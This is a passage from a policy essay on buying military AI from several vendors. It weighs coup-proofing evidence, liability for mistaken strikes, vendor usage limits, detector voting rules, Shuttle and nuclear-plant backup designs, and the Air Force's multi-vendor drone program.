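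Other studies disagree about whether precautions against coups deter attempts. *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, which covers 1961 to 2000, found that rival forces deter them. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, on the Middle East and North Africa, found that sophisticated precautions give rulers time but do not necessarily make officers less inclined to stage coups.

A coup attempt can also turn into a larger war, and De Bruin found that rival armed forces make this more likely. Powell (2014), in *Trading Coups for Civil War*, found more generally that efforts to prevent coups increase the risk of civil war.

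If De Bruin is right that rival forces help stop coups because their members have reasons to resist, such as fear of losing their jobs, then drones from a second company are no substitute. They will oppose a coup only if they are trained to or if someone with authority over them orders it. A military that buys drones from four companies and puts them all under one general therefore has none of the protection De Bruin describes. This evidence supports dividing authority more than it supports using different models.

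Some of the costs may not carry over either, because drones don't resent a rival unit, though their officers might. De Bruin also says the book is about countries with weaker norms against coups than the United States has, so its results may not apply to established democracies.

### The cost in fighting ability

Talmadge (2016), in *Different Threats, Different Militaries*, argues that besides creating rival forces, rulers who fear coups demote capable officers, restrict training, let headquarters decide even tactical matters and keep units from sharing information. Each of these measures hinders plotters but also makes it harder to fight a foreign army. Talmadge compares North and South Vietnam from 1954 to 1975 to show that the type of threat a government faces explains these choices better than democracy or foreign danger does.

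Pilster and Böhmelt (2011), in *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99*, conclude that a country fights worse the more it guards against coups relative to its opponent. According to *Recouping after Coup-Proofing*, leaders try to make up for this weakness with alliances or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

Because the measures are adopted together, this doesn't show that rival forces themselves weaken an army. Several of the measures Talmadge describes centralize authority or withhold data. A military could buy AI from several companies and still train hard, share information and let field officers decide. It would have to pay for the extra testing and integration, but it wouldn't have to adopt the other measures used in Saddam Hussein's army.

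### Who answers for a strike

Suppose a military uses products from three companies, and each product does what its contract requires. The first company's vision model labels a bus as a missile launcher with 80 percent confidence. The second company's platform displays everything above 75 percent as a red symbol marked "launcher", without the number. The third company's language model receives the symbol and puts the bus at the top of a target list. An analyst approves the target, and a commander orders the strike.

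Under international law, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, however many companies supplied them. Scharre writes that the person who uses an autonomous weapon remains responsible for making sure the attack is lawful. But that person may know very little about the target. Someone who launches a Harpy, a drone that searches for radars, judges the risk to civilians across a whole area without knowing which radar it will hit or what is next to that radar.

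Courts judge commanders mainly by what they knew or should have known at the time. If the platform did not show the commander the 80 percent figure, the commander may have acted reasonably, and perhaps nobody committed a crime. Cases that don't involve AI can also end without a conviction. After American fighters shot down two Black Hawks in 1994, only one officer, Captain Jim Wang of the AWACS crew, faced a court-martial, and the military jury acquitted him.

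Suing the companies is difficult too, at least in the United States. Relatives of people killed when the *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner sued the government and several companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis system. A federal appeals court rejected the suit in 1992, largely because the shootdown had happened in combat.

Even outside combat, military suppliers have strong protection. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a Marine who drowned in a helicopter whose escape hatch opened outward, the Supreme Court held that a supplier isn't liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government about any dangers it knew of that the government didn't. The warning requirement gives AI companies a reason to disclose flaws. The specification requirement is hard to apply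 to AI, because nobody can write a precise specification for how a neural network should recognize a bus.

A single integrated system is simpler to investigate because there is one company to question and one set of records, but that company may control the evidence against itself. With three companies, each has a reason to blame the other two, and the fault may lie in how their products fit together, as with the hidden confidence figure. The military can reduce both problems by keeping its own record of what each component received and passed on, and which version was running. This record would help engineers correct the fault even if no court punished anyone.

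### How far a vendor's limits should bind a government

A company can also try to prevent misuse through contracts that limit how customers use its AI. Researchers at Forethought see contracts as a promising way to share power, because a government can't change the terms alone. They want both sides to have enough bargaining power to veto particularly dangerous projects. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, critics of the company's limits objected to this kind of veto, arguing that voters can remove a government but not a company's executives.

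The objection is weaker when the limit forbids something illegal. An elected government has no right to stage a coup, so it loses no legitimate power if its weapons refuse to take part. But in a constitutional crisis, people may disagree about which orders are legal, and someone has to decide which ones the machines will follow. Forethought acknowledges that weapons trained to defer completely to a committee would let the committee stage a coup. If the systems interpret the law themselves, a lawyer may find a loophole that nobody tested.

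Limits that a company sets on lawful uses are harder to justify. The company may know better than the government how its model fails, which is a good reason for the government to listen to its warnings and run tests, but not to let it decide a country's defense policy. The company can still refuse to sell, as other suppliers can, and a government with several good alternatives can buy from another company. If only one company has a good enough model, its terms begin to constrain the government as a law would, though nobody voted for them.

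Having several providers protects a government from a disloyal company, but it also makes the limits that vendors place on their weapons less effective against a coup. If seven of eight companies insist that their weapons refuse illegal orders, a would-be dictator can buy from the eighth.

A legislature could close this gap by requiring every supplier to build the same refusal into its systems. This would also address the complaint that companies are making public policy. A ruler with enough votes in the legislature could repeal the law, but the repeal would at least be public, while a change to a classified contract might not be.

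## Designs that combine common direction with different systems

A law requiring every supplier's weapons to refuse illegal orders would apply one rule to systems that otherwise have little in common. A force can also put one commander in charge of batteries that run different models, or connect different models to one platform. In Boss and Gralla's simulation of command structures, hybrids generally outperformed both extremes, but the simulation dealt only with authority. Software hybrids are harder to get right because they cost more than a uniform system and help only if their parts fail at different times.

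### How many detectors must agree

Suppose that three detectors, each with its own model, watch the sky for missiles. Each one raises a false alarm for 1 percent of harmless objects and misses 10 percent of missiles, and their errors are independent. A voting rule sets how many of them must agree before the force acts:

- If one is enough, the force acts wrongly unless all three stay silent, so the false-alarm rate is 3 percent (1 − 0.99³). It misses a missile only if all three miss it, which happens 0.1 percent of the time (0.1³).
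- If two must agree, false alarms fall to 0.03 percent (3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³) and misses rise to 2.8 percent (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³).
- If all three must agree, false alarms fall to 0.0001 percent (0.01³), but the force misses 27 percent of missiles (1 − 0.9³).

The best voting rule depends on how bad each kind of error is and on how many harmless objects there are for every real target. With 100 harmless objects per target, acting on one vote instead of two is better only if missing a missile is more than about 109 times as bad as a false alarm. That may be true for a warship under missile attack, where a false alarm wastes an interceptor and a miss can sink the ship, but it probably isn't for a battery beside an airport.

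In an offensive strike, a target that escapes may turn up again, but nobody can undo an attack on the wrong building. With the same 100 harmless objects per target, requiring three votes instead of two is better if a wrong strike is more than about eight times as bad as letting a target escape, a condition easily met when the building might be a school.

A force can also apply different rules to different actions. One alarm could be enough to send people to shelters and two enough to launch interceptors, while an attack on the launch site would require all three and a person's approval.

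American nuclear missile crews already work under a voting rule. Each squadron of Minuteman missiles has five launch control centers, and normally crews in two of them have to turn their keys to launch. If only one crew does, a timer starts, and the others can cancel the launch before it runs out. The rule protects against a rogue crew but not against a false warning that reaches the president, because all the crews act on the same order.

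The detectors in the example may share errors too. The table shows what happens if a tenth of each detector's errors come from a cause that affects all three.

| Votes needed | False alarms, independent | False alarms, a tenth shared | Misses, independent | Misses, a tenth shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.0% | 2.8% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| Two | 0.03% | 0.12% | 2.8% | 3.3% |
| Three | 0.0001% | 0.10% | 27% | 25% |

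Shared errors barely change which voting rule is best. A third vote is still worthwhile when a wrong strike is about nine times as bad as a missed target. But shared errors make a unanimous alarm much less trustworthy. If one object in 10,000 is a missile, a unanimous alarm is right 99 percent of the time when the detectors are independent, but only 7 percent of the time when they share a tenth of their errors. An officer who wrongly assumed the detectors were independent would be nearly certain that the alarm meant an attack, when it was probably false.

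### Backups that other people wrote

The Space Shuttle had five identical computers. During launch and landing, four of them ran the same program, and each sent its own commands to the devices that moved the control surfaces. If one computer went wrong, the other three physically overpowered it. According to *Computers in Spaceflight*, a NASA history, engineers expected computer failures to destroy an aircraft with four such computers only four times in a billion flights. A programming error common to all four, with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the aircraft, would have been 250 times as dangerous.

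NASA therefore put different software in the fifth computer. Chevers's *Shuttle Avionics Software Development Trials, Tribulations, and Successes* describes how the backup, at first simple and temporary, became large and permanent. The version for the first glide tests took up about 12,000 words of computer memory. The version for orbital flight also had to navigate, and it grew to almost 100,000 words.

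In a companion paper, Humphrey and Price explain that NASA considered having completely isolated programmers write a full second version, but rejected this as too expensive. Instead, it had a contractor in a different place write a smaller program that could only bring the Shuttle to a safe orbit or landing. This program wasn't fully independent, because its testers saved money by reusing material from the primary program's tests. Chevers reports that in one test the two programs' results matched closely, but both were wrong.

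The backup also caused trouble. About 20 minutes before the planned first launch on April 10, 1981, astronauts and technicians could not start it, as the NASA engineer Jack Garman recounted in an article that NASA has excerpted. NASA postponed the launch by two days. The fault was a timing error in the primary system. Chevers writes that the Shuttle could have flown safely with the error, but engineers needed several days to establish that.

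NASA's *Space Shuttle Avionics System* lists, among the original conditions for the backup, that it should in no way degrade the primary system. Garman thought the backup had probably "done more damage to the system as a whole" than good. The primary program's developers felt less pressure once the crew's survival no longer depended on them alone, which resembles the shirking that Sagan warned about. Connecting the two programs also forced compromises in the primary one. According to the National Academies' *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996), no crew had used the backup in flight by then, so its record can't show whether it would have saved a Shuttle.

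The Airbus A320 airliner has two types of flight-control computer, with different processors and separately written software. The Boeing 777 runs one program on three makes of processor, which protects it against a flaw in one make but not against a mistake in the program.

### What nuclear regulators require

Nuclear plants face the same problem when they replace old safety equipment with digital controls. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) sets out the US policy in four points:

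1. The company applying for approval must look for faults that could disable several digital safety systems at once, in as much depth as the risk warrants.
2. It must analyze each such failure, using realistic assumptions, estimates of risk or both.
3. It must show that the plant can prevent or withstand the failure, or that the failure adds little risk. Otherwise the plant needs a different means of protection that the same fault is unlikely to disable.
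4. The control room must have displays and manual controls that the same fault is unlikely to disable, unless another arrangement is equally safe.

The analysis assumes that the shared failure happens, because the usual methods can't predict its likelihood. The second means of protection may also perform a different function from the first. For example, a reactor can stop its chain reaction with control rods or with boron dissolved in the cooling water, and a jammed rod doesn't affect the boron. The Commission sometimes lets a company rely on testing instead of variety, but few digital systems are simple enough to test completely.

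A military could copy the method by assuming that its vision model misreads every target for a day and then checking which defenses would still work. However, a reactor is fairly safe once it shuts down, whereas an air-defense battery that shuts down leaves a city unprotected, so the battery's backup has to be able to fight.

### Disagreement as an alarm

When detectors disagree, a force can ask a person to decide instead of counting votes. The three independent detectors would disagree on 27 percent of missiles and 3 percent of harmless objects. If one object in 10,000 is a missile, the person would see about 1,100 harmless objects for every missile, and might soon stop looking carefully.

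The person also has to be more accurate than the majority vote. In the split cases, a two-to-one majority misclassifies 10 percent of the missiles and 1 percent of the harmless objects, the same error rates as a single detector. Someone who looks at the same image for a few seconds may well do worse. Someone who can check a flight plan or call a radar station has a better chance, as in the nuclear false alarms, when officers could reach the sensors through a separate channel.

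Disagreement between systems is most useful when several of them, but not all, share a mistake. About 18 of the 48 AI-written missile-launch programs seemed to contain the same geometric error. Of the possible groups of three in which at least two programs had that error, roughly 85 percent would include a third program that was right. A majority vote would overrule the correct program without alerting anyone, while a rule that stopped at any disagreement would alert someone.

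Ghanem recommends that reviewers form their own judgment before they see the machine's answer, because people who read it first tend to adopt its assumptions. Forming a separate judgment takes time, which a missile attack may not allow. No public test shows how well any of these measures works with military AI.

### Choosing models that fail differently

A buyer who wants different systems can test which ones fail on the same inputs, rather than assume that systems from different companies make different mistakes. Suppose the buyer tests three models on 1,000 images of hidden launchers. Models A and B each miss 50, including 30 that both miss. Model C misses 70, but A also misses only seven of those.

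| Pair | Launchers missed if either model can raise the alarm | Launchers missed if both must agree |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 30 | 70 |
| A and C | 7 | 113 |

C is the worst of the three by itself but the best one to pair with A when one alarm is enough. If both models must raise an alarm, C is the worse choice for finding launchers, though it may still be better for avoiding false alarms. A military therefore has to choose its voting rule before it can choose its models.

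Joint failures are rare, so their rate is hard to estimate. With only seven in 1,000 images, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from three to 14 per 1,000. The images must also include the decoys and camouflage that an enemy would use. Ghanem points out that testers must repeat the measurement whenever a model changes. Shortcuts such as Tieman and Markou's compression measure can't replace the test, and the nuclear regulators likewise warn against relying only on a published method for scoring how diverse a system is.

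No military has publicly reported choosing its models this way. The Pentagon has published the names of its vendors but not how often their models fail together.

### A simple fallback

The most reliable check on a neural network may be a system that doesn't use AI, because it's unlikely to make the same mistakes. Leveson credits simple mechanical safeguards with preventing accidental nuclear detonations. Similarly, ordinary code could stop an air-defense battery from firing at anything that flies at an airliner's speed and height along an airliner's route. An enemy could exploit that rule by flying a drone the same way, so commanders would have to decide in advance when to lift it.

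A fallback usually does less than the system it replaces. If AI lets 20 people do the work of a 2,000-person targeting cell, those 20 can't do all of that work by hand if the AI fails. They might manage a few of the most important targets, if someone has already decided which those are and the staff still know how to find them.

Skills fade when people don't use them. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars after GPS became standard, then brought it back in 2015 because an enemy might jam or destroy the satellites. The problem is worse for AI staff work, because people practice without the software less often as it becomes more reliable.

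The practice also has to start from a bad situation. Shuttle engineers realized that a crew would switch to the backup only after a massive failure, when the spacecraft might already be close to its limits, but that they had rarely tested the backup under those conditions. They devised about 100 extra stress cases and combined them into 37 simulated runs. The military equivalent would be switching off the AI in the middle of an exercise, when the map is already wrong and orders are half carried out. There is no published account of a military doing this with a system like Maven and measuring how much its performance fell.

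### Open interfaces and the Air Force's drones

The best-documented military attempt to combine common direction with different AI systems is the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft program, which is developing drones that fly alongside piloted fighters and take instructions from their pilots. The program depends on an open interface, a public or customer-owned standard that lets one company's product replace another's. According to the Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*, the government owns the standard, and several companies' products follow it.

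Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight* explains that the standard separates flight software, which keeps the drone in the air safely, from mission software, which works out how to carry out the pilot's instructions. On February 24, 2026, an Anduril drone flew a series of test maneuvers with mission software from the company Shield AI, then switched to Anduril's own without landing and repeated them.

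This showed that the parts are interchangeable, at least in a planned test, but not that one program can take over after the other has failed or that the two make different mistakes. Since both programs flew the same maneuvers, the Air Force may have some of the data it needs to compare them, but it hasn't published a comparison.

An accident provided better evidence for variety. On April 6, the program's other type of drone, built by General Atomics, crashed shortly after takeoff. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot miscalculation involving the aircraft's weight, and says the drone resumed flying on May 21. In the meantime, an Air Force exercise went ahead with Anduril's drone. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs the program, told Breaking Defense that it "never missed a beat" thanks to the "resilient, multi-vendor approach". Helfrich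 has an interest in saying so, and losing half the types in a test program is much easier to absorb than losing half a force in battle. But if both drones had used the same autopilot, the Air Force would probably have had to ground both.

The variety may not last. In June the Air Force chose General Atomics and Anduril to build the first drones (Mehta and Marrow, 2026, *Air Force picks General Atomics, Anduril to build first CCA drone wingmen*). The contest to supply the mission software is still open, with Collins Aerospace and Shield AI competing against Anduril. If one of them wins the whole contract, two different aircraft will carry the same AI. The open interface would make that AI easier to replace after someone finds a flaw, but it wouldn't stop the flaw from affecting both aircraft types at once.

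### Whether sharing one layer undoes the variety in another

Using different models on a shared platform still protects a force against errors in the models, but not against errors in whatever they share. In November 2014, two of the three sensors that measure the angle of the airflow on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 froze in nearly the same position. The flight computers accepted the two matching readings, rejected the third, which was correct, and pushed the nose down. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the pilots regained control. The A321 has the same mix of different computers as the A320, but the mix didn't help because all the computers received the same bad readings.

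Different detectors that depend on one radar share its errors. If the radar reports a nonexistent missile once in 1,000 observations, no voting rule can bring the false alarm rate much below 0.1 percent. A shared archive of training images can have a similar effect, since Cohen and colleagues proved that models trained on the same data can all miss a case that the data leave out.

The Shuttle's designers limited this problem without cutting all the connections. The backup took only essential data from the primary computers, compared the four copies, and checked whether the values were plausible. It sent nothing back, so its own faults couldn't spread to them. A military could give each model its own route to the raw sensor data and let the platform collect only the answers. The platform would also have to display every answer, because showing only the majority's choice would hide disagreement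 from the person who should investigate it.

Separate routes also create risks. Leveson describes a safety analysis of a fictional missile-defense system, modeled on the American one, in which orders to enable and disable firing travel on different channels. If the enable order is delayed, it can arrive after the disable order, leaving the launcher ready to fire at an object that headquarters has already recognized as friendly.

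The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires reviewers to assess connected systems by the standard for the most safety-critical one. Maven is spreading from targeting into logistics and budgeting. Under the same rule, the military would have to either test Maven's budgeting tools as strictly as its targeting tools or keep the two disconnected.
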